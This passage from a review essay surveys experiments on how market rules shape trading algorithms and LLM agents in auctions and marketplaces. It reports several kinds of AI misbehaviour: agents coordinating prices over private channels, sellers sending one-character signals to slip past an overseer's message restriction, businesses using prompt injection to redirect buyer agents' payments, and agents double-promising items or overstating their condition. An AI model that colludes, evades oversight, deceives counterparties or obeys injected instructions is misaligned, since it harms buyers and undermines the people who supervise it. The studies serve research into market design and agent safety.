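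This is good evidence that a market rule can change what algorithms learn, because only the tick differs between the cases. However, the cap works for only four of the paper's five learning algorithms, and ordinary Q-learning is the exception. Q-learners often settled on offers above the highest stable price, so a smaller tick might not firmly limit their markup. Calvano, Dou, Colliard and their co-authors all studied Q-learning, so the collusion they found could be the hardest to prevent this way.

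A smaller tick might also affect learned spoofing. In April 2023 the average spread in Cisco and Intel was almost exactly one tick, which suggests that a smaller tick would let the spread narrow. In Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas's model, a narrower spread makes spoofing worthwhile for fewer market makers. But a smaller tick could also leave fewer shares waiting at the best price, so a smaller fake order would be enough to change the imbalance. It is an open question which effect would be larger.

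### Fees, timing and what rivals can see

Fees have a less predictable effect. *Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?* varied the maker's rebate in a simulated market where the market makers were learning algorithms. Takers' net costs didn't consistently rise or fall as the rebate increased, so an exchange couldn't assume that a bigger rebate would make the algorithms compete harder.

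*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) varied when pricing algorithms update their prices and what they know about their rivals. Algorithms that ignored rivals' prices could end up charging high prices when they all updated simultaneously, but this outcome was very sensitive to differences in timing. Algorithms that could see a rival's current price learned to reward cooperation and punish price cuts, and this behaviour was much less sensitive to timing. Collusion was again fragile when they saw only the rival's average price since their own last update. The paper concludes that regulators should focus on what information algorithms can use.

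An order book that continuously displays current prices gives algorithms the kind of information that made collusion most robust in this experiment. Frequent batch auctions could reduce collusion by publishing prices less often. But they would also make orders take effect at the same moment, and algorithms that ignore their rivals were most likely to settle on high prices under that condition. The experiment used sellers setting prices, so an exchange would need to test both effects with trading algorithms before relying on either.

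## LLM agents in auctions and order books

A Q-learning program starts with no information about markets and may need millions of trades to find a good strategy. An LLM agent, a program in which a large language model chooses the actions, can trade sensibly from the first round because it is given the rules in plain English and was trained on a lot of writing about markets. Economists can judge how well a market of such agents works by comparing it with human experiments that are more than sixty years old.

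### What the rules achieve without clever traders

In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Smith (1962) divided a class at random into buyers and sellers of an imaginary good. Each buyer's card gave the most they could pay for one unit, and each seller's card gave the least they could accept. The market was a continuous double auction, in which anyone could call out a price or accept one at any moment. A buyer and seller who agreed on a price dropped out until the next trading period.

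The first experiment had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with limits from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. At $2.00, six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade, so theory predicts six trades at that price. Those buyers' limits add up to $15.75 and those sellers' limits to $8.25, so the traders can gain at most $7.50 in total. But if each buyer traded with the seller who had the same limit, all 22 people would trade and nobody would gain anything. A market's efficiency is the gain its traders achieve as a percentage of the maximum.

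Nobody in the class knew anyone else's limit, yet the market was 100% efficient in the fifth period, because the six pairs who traded were all people who should have traded. The average price in that period was $2.03, and the typical distance of prices from $2.00 had fallen to 3.5%, from 11.8% in the first period.

A simple program can do nearly as well as human traders, so the traders' skill may not explain this result. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls teaching a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon after the 1987 crash. His students wrote trading algorithms and wanted to compete against one of his, so he and Dan Gode wrote a strategy in one line of code. A buyer bid a random amount between zero and its limit, and a seller asked a random amount between its limit and $200. Twelve copies of this program captured about 99% of the possible gains,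 as much as the human traders had. Sunder and Gode thought the result was due to a bug and spent months looking for it.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, studied programs that bid at random, which they called zero-intelligence traders. They concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure. Buyers with the highest limits make the highest bids on average, and the auction gives priority to the best price, so the traders with most to gain tend to trade with each other. When Gode and Sunder let the programs trade at a loss, efficiency fell to about 90% at best, according to Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. In later work, Gode and Sunder changed the rules one at a time and found that public bids, price priority and repeated chances to negotiate all raised efficiency.

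Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the ban on losing trades isn't really a market rule, because an exchange can't stop a buyer from overpaying without knowing what the good is worth to that buyer. They also show that random traders' prices keep fluctuating, with a standard deviation about five times that of human traders. Market rules are therefore much of the reason goods reach the right people, provided that traders refuse to lose money, but settling on a price seems to require some learning. Even with human traders, the rules don't guarantee competitive prices. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports that prices consistently moved away from the competitive level when some traders had market power.

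The result for random traders also depends on their errors being independent. Suppose five sellers each have a one-in-two chance of asking too much. If their errors are independent, all five ask too much at once only one time in 32. The rest of the time, a buyer can go to a cheaper seller. If all five share the same misjudgement, they all ask too much half the time. Gode and Sunder's traders were copies of one program, but each drew its own random numbers. Copies of a language model share their training and often their instructions, so they are more likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

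### Smith's market with LLM traders

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated Smith's first experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had ten runs of five rounds, with 22 copies of that model in each market. A round lasted up to 300 turns. On each turn, one randomly chosen agent that had not yet traded could improve on the best price on its own side, accept the best price on the other side, or do nothing.

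The table gives results for the first and fifth rounds. The efficiency figures for Smith's class follow from his records of who traded.

| Traders | Trades (theory predicts 6) | Typical distance of prices from $2.00 | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6, then 3.5 | 20.1%, then 15.6% | 47%, then 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4, then 4.1 | 24.7%, then 28.1% | 83%, then 72% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5, then 6.2 | 27.6%, then 11.7% | 79%, then 91% |
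| Smith's class | 5, then 6 | 11.8%, then 3.5% | at least 67%, then 100% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini improved steadily, as the human traders did. It's surprising that the smallest model did best, but Struski and colleagues did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size.

The main problem was haggling. Most agents improved on the best price by only one cent, and GPT-5.4 agents usually would not trade until the gap between bid and offer had almost closed. Closing a two-dollar gap this way takes about 200 improvements, so a round could end while willing buyers and sellers were still a few cents apart. Gemini agents traded sooner, accepting prices across a gap of about 50 cents.

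GPT-5.4 agents also made a mistake that looks shared rather than independent. Once one side of the market had made an opening offer, agents on the other side nearly always opened at their own limit, which left them no profit. Random traders would have made a wide range of opening offers.

All three models traded under the same rules and with the same prompt, so the differences between them come from the models. Struski and colleagues did not vary the rules, so how much the rules contributed is unknown. They acknowledge that more turns would probably have produced more trades. A larger minimum price step might have done the same by making one-cent haggling impossible. Running random traders under the same 300-turn limit would also help. Such traders often close the gap between bid and ask in one step, so they would probably finish in time, and if they did, the limit alone couldn't explain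 the lost trades.

LLM traders have done better than people in a different kind of market. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used an experiment known for producing price bubbles among human traders. Participants hold cash that earns 5% a period and shares that pay an average dividend of 0.7 a period, so a share is worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05, or 14. The experimenters buy back the shares at 14 after 30 periods. In each period, everyone submits orders at the same time.

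Averaged over 19 human markets, the price was typically about 21 away from the correct value of 14. In markets of 20 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was typically off by 0.7. Even GPT-3.5, the least accurate of six models (all now old), was off by only about 5. In the Gemini 1.5 Pro markets, prices were well below 14, although any agent could have profited by buying. Henning and colleagues never saw prices that low in the human markets.

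The contrast with Smith's market probably arises because an agent can work out the value of 14 from its instructions but can discover the $2.00 price only from other traders' behaviour. The matching rule may matter too, since agents that all submit orders at once can't spend the period outbidding one another by a cent. Neither study tested these explanations.

### Letting sellers send messages

Agents built on language models can also talk to one another, if the marketplace lets them. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps sellers collude. In this test, five sellers and five buyers, all using GPT-4.1, traded metal for 30 rounds. The metal cost the sellers $80 per lot, and the buyers valued it at $100. Each agent could trade one lot per round, at the average of the matched bid and ask. In ten sessions the sellers could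 send one another a message each round, and in ten others they couldn't.

Later sessions added an overseer, a message from the seller's chief executive, or both. The overseer was another language model that read the messages, and the sellers' prompt included a warning that they would lose their licence if they colluded. The chief executive told sellers that management was tracking their average sale price and would decommission them if margins weren't healthy. The last column below is an estimate, obtained by dividing total profit by the average profit per lot.

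| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | about 80 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | about 43 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | about 58 |
| Messages and chief executive's demand | $96.26 | $378 | about 23 |
| Messages, overseer and demand | $96.16 | $450 | about 28 |

Sellers who could send messages asked for higher and more similar prices, and a language model that read their reasoning found more signs of coordination. Only the message channel, which is a market rule, differed between the first two conditions, so it probably caused this change in behaviour. Its effect on trade prices and profits is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. Even if the sellers were colluding, they seem to have lost about half their sales and earned less.

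In Agrawal and colleagues' market of five identical buyers and five identical sellers, supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100. They treat the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price and anything above it as a possible sign of collusion, although prices up to $100 are also competitive. They also count one-cent price cuts as a possible signal between sellers, but Struski and colleagues found the same cuts throughout markets where the agents couldn't send messages. The high prices and tiny cuts may just be how these models bargain.

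The prompt raised prices more than the rule did. Allowing messages raised the average price by $2.81, and adding the chief executive's demand to the prompt raised it by another $5.74, well outside the margin of error. The demand tied the sellers' survival to their average price, and they kept that price high even though they sold less. Similarly, *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) found that LLM traders in a simulated stock market consistently followed their assigned strategies.

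Oversight lowered prices, but only when there was no pressure from the chief executive. The oversight combined a warning in the prompt with a restriction: if the overseer gave the sellers' messages its worst score, all further messages were cut to five characters. Some sellers then sent a single "~" or "↓", apparently to suggest holding or lowering the price. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the warning from that of the restriction.

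### A private channel in a sealed-bid auction

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a similar test with 13 models. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds, and could see past trades but not one another's current bids. An optional chat channel let them send private messages to anyone in the market. The prompt gave the traders one goal, to maximise profit, and did not mention coordination.

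Agents of every model used the channel to propose minimum prices or take turns winning. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, read the logs and scored how illegal the conduct looked. The share of games scoring at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. The rules were the same in these games, so the range reflects differences between the models, and perhaps the effect of their writing styles on o3's scores.

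The account quotes many proposals but includes no price comparison with games without messages, so it can't show how much the agreements cost buyers. The prompt may also have encouraged the behaviour, because it described each agent as purely an execution algorithm and another system as responsible for risk checks.

In some games, agents could not message others on the same side of the market, and sellers made deals with buyers instead. In one such deal, a seller running on Claude Opus 4 agreed to ask 40 while the buyer bid 64, and they traded at 52. The auction set the price at the midpoint of the matched bid and ask, so both could make offers more generous than 52 to get ahead of rivals and still trade at the price they had agreed. In an ordinary order book, the trade would take place at the price of whichever order was already waiting, 40 or 64, so one of them would have got a worse price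 than agreed.

This is a good example of an unintended strategy, because the midpoint rule lets the agents exaggerate at no cost. It isn't clearly collusion, since 52 may have been a competitive price. The rivals who bid without a private deal lost out.

### Talking about a cartel and enforcing one

A cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who cheats. Tran and Yu tested both Q-learning programs and LLM agents for such punishment by forcing price cuts and watching how rivals responded. Of nine prompted models or set-ups in a pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit wasn't clearly above the competitive level.

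No LLM trader in the trading-market experiment punished a rival unless its prompt told it to, even when traders could see one another's orders. In a version with messages, agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small model, mostly proposed acting together, but none punished cheating or threatened to. This weakens the evidence from the two auction experiments, which relied heavily on what agents wrote. A message proposing a price floor shows that a model will suggest price-fixing, which is a legal risk for its owner, but it doesn't show that agents would keep to the floor.

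Many of the cartel-like results arose because the agents traded in much the same way whatever the market conditions. A well-informed trader should place larger orders when there is more random trading to hide them, but Qwen3-8B traders hardly adjusted. On Tran and Yu's scale, where 0 is competitive trading and 1 is what a cartel would do, they scored −5.10 in a market with little random trading and 1.37 in one with a lot. Similar orders therefore looked far more aggressive than competitive trading in the first market and collusive in the second.

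Reinforcement learning can add real enforcement, depending on which opponent the agent trains against. Tran and Yu trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices against three kinds of opponent and then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself.

| Opponent in training | What the agent learned | Response when its copy cut the price by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | A fixed markup near the competitive price | None |
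| A rival that repeated the agent's last price | To keep its price high | None, so the cut paid |
| A rival that often undercut | To match price cuts | Matched in full, so the cut lost money |

The table's last row describes the clearest training run. Only four of nine runs produced agents that enforced high prices in this way. In those four runs, pairs of agents from the second and third rows both charged about twice their cost and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. An exchange looking only at prices and profits couldn't tell them apart, but a new competitor could easily undercut the agents in the second row and not those in the third.

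Against the undercutting rival, a price war would have earned the model more than matching the rival's cuts, but the model tried one only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 opportunities. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model tries. When the researchers forced a price war in one response out of ten, the model learned it. Tabular Q-learning programs, which try every price, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, though they needed about 30 times as much experience. These tests used small models and only two competitors, and larger models might explore more. Still, the results suggest that a firm training an agent in a simulator should choose the simulated rivals carefully.

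### Copies of the same model

Most of these experiments use identical agents, which could make both shared mistakes and collusion more likely than in a mixed market. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this in a repeated pricing game. Identical agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level, compared with 10% when the agents differed in patience and 7% when they had unequal access to data. Adding more competitors or pairing an LLM with a Q-learning program also broke up the collusion, but mixing larger and smaller models did not, because one led and the other followed.

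Of these differences, a marketplace can most easily control access to data, but giving some traders less information has obvious drawbacks. Sellers in the experiment also set prices rather than trading through an order book. Mixing models is less reliable in the trading experiments. Agrawal and colleagues found that the average price for a mixed group of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers fell between the averages for the two single-model groups. Henning and colleagues ran three markets with six models each, and one still produced a bubble.

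Central banks are worried about the same problem on a larger scale. If many asset managers rely on a few language models, they may all buy or sell at once. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, announced a joint simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to study this risk. *Project Logos* (2026) will compare portfolio managers built on language models with ones that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The project's poster also lists tests of behaviour under stress and of possible interventions. The launch announcement contains no experimental results.

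### Agents in live markets

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that some brokers already let AI agents place and cancel orders for customers. Slides by Lopez-Lira mention LLM-based investment strategies already managing 50 million. As with other traders, an LLM agent has a reason to seek rebates only if its owner receives them.

When Nandi and colleagues gave language models lawful market-making tasks in a simulated order book, the only conduct alerts were for agents trading with themselves, not for spoofing. This result is reassuring about those tasks, but simulations often omit the costs that shape behaviour on real exchanges. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested trading agents in simulated, historical or live markets, and found only 47 that explicitly included transaction costs. The double-auction experiments by Struski,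 Agrawal and their colleagues had no exchange fees, rebates or message charges, so they can't show whether an LLM agent would discover rebate harvesting or send fewer orders if each one cost money.

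## LLM agents in marketplaces for goods and services

An exchange can rank offers by price and then by time because every share of a company is the same. Restaurants are harder to rank because a customer may want empanadas, free parking and a low price, and a restaurant's listing may not mention the parking. The customer's agent has to search, read descriptions, ask questions and choose. The rules that matter therefore differ from those of an exchange, and include how many results a search returns, what sellers may write, how reputation works and whether an accepted offer reserves the item.

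If one model behaves differently when a rule changes, the rule is probably responsible. But when behaviour varies between models under the same rule, the models are part of the cause, and a newer one may not have the same fault.

### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated marketplace built at Microsoft, where customers' agents deal with agents for restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent can search, send messages and pay. A business's agent can answer questions and propose an order at a stated price. The main experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

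A customer values an order at twice the average price of the items if it meets every requirement, and at zero otherwise. If the average price is $10, a customer who pays $9 for a meal gains $11 if it meets every requirement, but loses $9 if the restaurant lacks the required parking.

The agents usually paid for the first proposal when three arrived one after another. Microsoft's web summary of the project, *Magentic Marketplace*, reports that GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B chose the first every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 93.3% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 86.7% and GPT-OSS-20B in 80%. The lowest rate in the paper was 60%, for GPT-4.1 choosing contractors. These percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only about 15 choices, but the pattern is the same across very different models.

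No rule in this marketplace rewarded speed. Unlike on an exchange, a fast seller might even win with a worse offer, although Bansal and colleagues do not report whether the later proposals were better. If all three proposals were equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first. Either way, businesses would have a reason to spend money on replying quickly, much as trading firms spend it on faster connections.

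The bias seems to depend on offers arriving one at a time. When GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash saw three identical businesses together in search results, they chose each about equally often. A marketplace might therefore weaken the bias by holding proposals briefly and showing them all at once, as a batch auction does with orders, though nobody has tested this in this setting. Newer models might also learn to wait, but the first offer still swayed the GPT-5.4 agents in Struski and colleagues' double auction.

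### More options, worse choices

In Microsoft's marketplace, longer search results reduced customers' total gains, even though an agent can read a hundred listings in the time a person takes to read one. The table gives the approximate gains; the best possible total was about 2,200.

| Customer's model | 3 search results | 100 search results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 2,000 | 1,100 |
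| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

(Microsoft's text gives 1,400 for GPT-5's second figure, but its chart and the 44% fall reported in the paper both fit 1,100.)

Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted nearly all of them and still did worse. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the first-offer bias partly explains the worse result, because an agent that writes to many unsuitable businesses is more likely to get its first proposal from one of them.

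The length of the list caused the decline, since nothing else changed. But the decline ranged from about 4% for GPT-4o to 65% for Sonnet 4, so it also depended heavily on the model. A model that checked each proposal against the customer's requirements would decline much less, and GPT-5 might have done this with more reasoning.

Long lists can also lead most agents to the same seller. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated 50 companies' agents choosing among 20 freight carriers every day for 30 days. The agents used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each agent ranked three carriers, and the platform offered the agent's load to each in turn until one had room. On the first day, 34 to 38 of the 50 GPT agents picked the same carrier. That carrier was also the most popular first choice among Claude and Gemini agents.

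Each agent saw its own random selection of carriers. Demand became much more concentrated once these lists grew beyond about ten carriers, except among Claude agents, for which the length made no difference. Ezaki and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the greater overlap between longer lists. A favourite carrier appears on about 8 of the 50 lists when each list has three carriers, and on about 38 when each has 15.

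The market's other rules then spread some of the demand out again. A full carrier turned loads away and raised its price the next day in proportion to its excess demand, so a carrier asked to move three times its capacity charged 20% more. Agents responded by trying cheaper carriers, including some that nobody had rated yet.

Showing each carrier's remaining capacity cut concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' gains. Shuffling the lists, showing carriers' popularity and mixing models from the three companies had no clear effect. The capacity result is good evidence for a disclosure rule, because it required no change to the models. It also suggests that agents crowded onto one carrier because they had no information that it would be full, which a better model would have lacked too.

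### Listings written to fool the agent

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put false claims in their descriptions. Some businesses invented awards or satisfied customers, and some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, planting text that looks like an instruction to the agent reading it, such as an order to always choose this restaurant.

GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were very vulnerable to prompt injection, which often redirected all of their payments to the dishonest business. The two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, also paid more to businesses with fake awards and reviews. Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was affected only by the most aggressive injections.

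All the models faced the same marketplace rules, so this is mainly a weakness of particular models. But the rules made the attack possible, because nobody checked the descriptions. A marketplace that verified awards and reviews would protect customers with weak models as well as those with strong ones.

### Undercutting until the sellers fail

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) found that sellers set prices too low, whereas agents in some of the price-fixing experiments kept them too high. Five agents sold the same product to about 30 customers a day for a simulated year. Each seller started with $500, had costs of $1 per unit, and left the market when its money ran out. Every customer compared a few sellers and bought from the cheapest. The table gives results from three runs per model, with each customer comparing three sellers.

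| Sellers' model | Sellers that went bankrupt | Final average price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

Gemini and GPT sellers undercut one another until they sold below cost, and the survivors then raised their prices. Under the same rules, Sonnet sellers settled on prices that earned a modest profit, so much of the difference comes from the models. Karten and colleagues compare the collapse to the flash crash, but these sellers failed because they set prices that lost money, not because they withdrew their offers.

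The experiment varied how many sellers each customer compared. When customers compared all five, over 65% of sellers went bankrupt with every model, even when the prompt told all five never to price below cost. According to the paper's introduction, outcomes can get worse when sellers see more of their rivals' prices, but the experiment did not vary this.

If the sellers obeyed that prompt, selling below cost can't explain those failures. The rules of the simulation are a simpler explanation. When every customer sees every price, the cheapest seller can take all the sales. Sellers also paid $2 a day in overheads and, according to the paper's profit formula, a daily tax of 5% on their cash. A seller with $500 and no sales would be bankrupt in 51 days even if it never cut its price. A real marketplace that made prices easy to compare would also put pressure on its sellers, but few sellers would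 have to pay a tax like that.

Training also helped. Karten and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, and rewarded it for keeping the market healthy. In markets with the trained sellers, 68% of their untrained competitors survived, up from none. At least part of the collapse therefore came from a fault that training could correct.

### False identities and double promises

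Karten and colleagues' other experiment simulated a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers. One dishonest trader controlled up to nine of the seller accounts and advertised poor cars as good ones. The researchers wrote this fraud into the experiment, so it tests whether buyers notice the fraud, not whether agents would think of it themselves.

A seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When a dishonest account fell below 0.3, the trader replaced it with a new one, which started at 0.8. Dishonest accounts typically fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, so a new account looked much more trustworthy than a used one. The high starting score was meant to give newcomers a fair chance, but it made it profitable to keep opening accounts.

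Buyers running on Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 still avoided most of the fraud. When nine of the 12 accounts were dishonest, the trader running them got 10–17% of sales revenue. But honest sellers suffered too, because buyers made about six bids a round, down from ten when three accounts were dishonest. In one test with Gemini buyers, telling them to compare each car's price, description and seller reputation cut the dishonest share of revenue by about 30%.

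The study did not test a lower starting reputation, which would make new accounts less useful to a cheat but could shut out honest newcomers. In the freight experiment, unrated carriers got work when the popular ones were full, which suggests that a lower starting reputation needn't shut out newcomers where sellers have limited capacity.

In another second-hand market, agents broke promises even though fraud was not written into the simulation. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days, then had a different model control 20 of them for another week. Accepting an offer did not reserve the item, so a seller could accept several offers for one phone. All five models tested, including the recent GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tried to do this under ordinary instructions.

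Adding sales targets and deadlines to the agents' instructions raised the number of agreed deals from 1,457 to 1,921, and every model tried to double-promise more often. When the agents were instructed, in a third set of instructions, to exploit other traders, the share of sellers' deals that went through with a missing item or an overstated condition rose from 15.4% to 33.4%, and reached 55.5% for GPT-5.4.

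Double-promising resembles a market maker's duplicate quotes on several exchanges, except that a market maker can cancel the spare quotes before anyone accepts them. The marketplace could prevent double-promising by reserving an item as soon as the seller accepts an offer. Wang and colleagues left this rule out because people on real second-hand sites often arrange sales by message. The instructions clearly affect how often agents break their promises, but agents can break them because the marketplace doesn't reserve items.

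### Quality the buyer can't judge

A car owner may not know, even after paying, whether the car needed an expensive repair. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested GPT-5.1 in a market of this kind with four sellers and four customers. Each customer has an even chance of a small or a large problem, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who doesn't buy gets 1.6. Sellers post a price for each treatment under one of three rules:

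- **Free market:** the seller can give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.
- **Verifiability:** the customer can see which treatment they got, so the seller has to charge the price for that treatment.
- **Liability:** the seller has to solve the problem.

Verifiability should work through prices. A seller who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one earns 1 either way, so has no reason to cheat. A seller who charges 4 and 7 earns 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, so customers should expect to get the cheap one whatever their problem.

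GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated goal charged average prices of 4 and 7 when they met customers only once. Every customer bought anyway, and fraud was widespread. All customers bought from these sellers under liability, but none did in the free market.

Erlei and Meub then let the same agents trade for 16 rounds and compared them with people in an earlier experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. Undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment for a large problem. Efficiency is 0 if nobody trades and 1 if total income is as high as possible.

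| Rule | Undertreatment: people | Undertreatment: GPT-5.1 | Efficiency: people | Efficiency: GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free market | 73% | almost 100% | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Free market, sellers identifiable | 64% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Verifiability | 53% | 100% | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Verifiability, sellers identifiable | 36% | 99% | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The efficiency levels of people and agents aren't directly comparable, because human sellers without customers also received 1.6, which changes the zero point. Verifiability helped people but seemed to lower the efficiency of the agents' market from 0.47 to 0.09.

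Most of that fall seems to come from an uneven draw of customers' problems. The sellers' profits show that they gave the cheap treatment nearly every time under both rules, so only customers with small problems got help. In the free market, 77% of customers bought, at an average price of 4.66, and the average customer earned 1.61. This is possible only if about 63% of the buyers had small problems. The same calculation gives 40% under verifiability. With an even split of problems in both markets, efficiency would be about 0.25 in the free market and 0.31 with verifiability.

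The difference in fraud is more reliable. Verifiability made people cheat less, but GPT-5.1 sellers still undertreated nearly every large problem because customers looked at how low the prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave the seller. Verifiability might work with a model that reasoned about these incentives. Liability doesn't depend on such reasoning, because it rules out undertreatment directly.

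The sellers' instructions had a larger effect than verifiability. When sellers were instructed to care only about fairness or only about the total gain, undertreatment in the free market fell below 7%. But sellers who maximised the total gain lost money, which means few owners would choose that instruction.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) likewise found that agents came closer to the result the designer intended under strategy-proof rules, which make it best for everyone to state their preferences honestly. Even under these rules, some models behaved more rationally than others.

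### Mediators, contracts and punishments

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares seven ways of protecting traders from cheats. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods and could benefit only from the other two, so they had to barter. An agent could accept a trade, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen prompted every agent to maximise its own gain.

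Programs that always cheated joined after rounds 50, 100 and 150, and made up 16 of the 34 traders by the end. The table gives the honest agents' average gains.

| Added rule | Rounds 1–50, before the cheats arrived | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral mediator that carries out the trade | 359 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop partners and seek new ones | 339 | 1,352 |
| Automatic fines and suspensions | 318 | 1,288 |
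| None, only messages | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge, for a fee | 206 | 852 |
| Paying to punish another agent | 189 | 685 |

If both sides of a trade used the mediator, neither could cheat. Using it was free and took one step. Contracts were also enforced, but agents had to propose, review and sign them. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only send messages.

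The market without extra rules declined but did not collapse, even when almost half the traders were cheats. Markets under the complaint and punishment rules were already doing badly in the first 50 rounds, so their totals were low largely because the rules harmed honest agents, and only partly because they failed to stop the cheats.

Ng and Shen ran each rule once, with one model. In a later test they replaced the simple cheats with LLM agents instructed to do damage, and the first version of those instructions raised honest agents' gains by 14%. Ng and Shen think these agents were useful trading partners, but the increase could also mean that results vary a lot from run to run. The gap between the mediator and paid punishment is large enough to take seriously, but the gaps that put contracts and reputation below no rule at all are not.

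The best attack reduced gains in the mediated market by 13.3%. The attackers sent 1,099 private messages that mixed true facts about past trades with unverifiable claims about motives, and made 766 attractive offers to waste honest agents' time and attention. These offers served much the same purpose as quote stuffing and were free to send.

### Agents that hire one another

Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *When Agent Markets Arrive*, created a market in which 25 agents posted tasks and bid to do one another's work. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GLM-4.7 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano. After seeing the work, the agent that posted the task decided whether to pay the full bid or as little as half.

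Paying half the price always earned the poster more on that task, yet posters paid an average of 98% of the price for fully correct work. Reputation probably helped, since every payment went on both sides' records. Liu and colleagues count a deal as disputed if the poster paid less than 95%, which happened in about 42% of deals. In roughly four in five of these disputes, the work was inadequate.

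Trade between model families fell from 86% to 67% of deals when Liu and colleagues showed agents which family the other traders belonged to. Random matching would give about 83%, so agents had hardly favoured their own family until they could recognise it. Disputes rose when agents were told to be honest, because they judged poor work more harshly. The researchers tried each rule change only once, but the drop in trade between families was large and is a plausible effect of the disclosure.

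The paper also says that an agent's role in the market overrides differences between models. It doesn't test this claim, and posters still behaved differently depending on their model. Those running on GLM underpaid for 16.7% of adequate work, compared with 2.0% for those running on GPT.

### Payment standards and the price of a message

Software that lets sellers charge agents already exists. Under x402, a payment standard from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a server answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent's software pays and sends the request again. Bansal and colleagues describe Google's Agent Payment Protocol, which uses cryptographically signed "mandates" for payments that agents start. Google developed it with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. Aldridge points out that agents now have standards for using tools, paying and proving their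 identity, but none for deciding who gets a scarce item.

These standards do not specify what the marketplace itself charges. A commission on completed sales would not discourage floods of messages like those in Ng and Shen's market, because conversations that end without a sale would be free. A fee per message would discourage them, but it would also penalise careful shoppers. With 100 search results, Gemini 2.5 Flash sent about 110 messages per customer in Microsoft's marketplace, while GPT-4.1 sent at most about ten. At one cent per message, Gemini's customer would pay about $1.10 in fees on a $10 meal, and GPT-4.1's customer would pay at most about ten cents.

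Agents also pay for their own computing, so each decision costs them a small amount. In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, each contract represented ten tasks, so the cost of deciding what to bid was small compared with the reward. When they reduced this to one task per contract, deciding cost more than the trade was worth, and agents went bankrupt.

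## Does the evidence from trading algorithms carry over to LLM agents?

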